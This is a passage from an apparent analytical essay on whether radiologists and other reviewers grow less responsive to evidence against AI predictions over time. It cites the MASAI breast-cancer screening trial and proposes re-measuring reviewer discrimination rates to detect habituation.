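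Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers respond less to contrary evidence about AI predictions over time. The experiments with dissenting models, lists of evidence and written arguments mostly lasted one session. In MASAI, which ran for 20 months, the advantage of AI support in cancer detection grew from about 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. But growing trust in an AI could also make people less willing to consider evidence against its predictions.

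To detect habituation, an organisation would have to measure D_w and D_c again after several months, using cases whose correct answers it has since learned. If only D_c has fallen, reviewers have become better at dismissing bad objections. If both have halved, the trigger in the example would prevent about five errors per 1,000 cases instead of ten, and reviewers might still spend the same 37.5 minutes on it.
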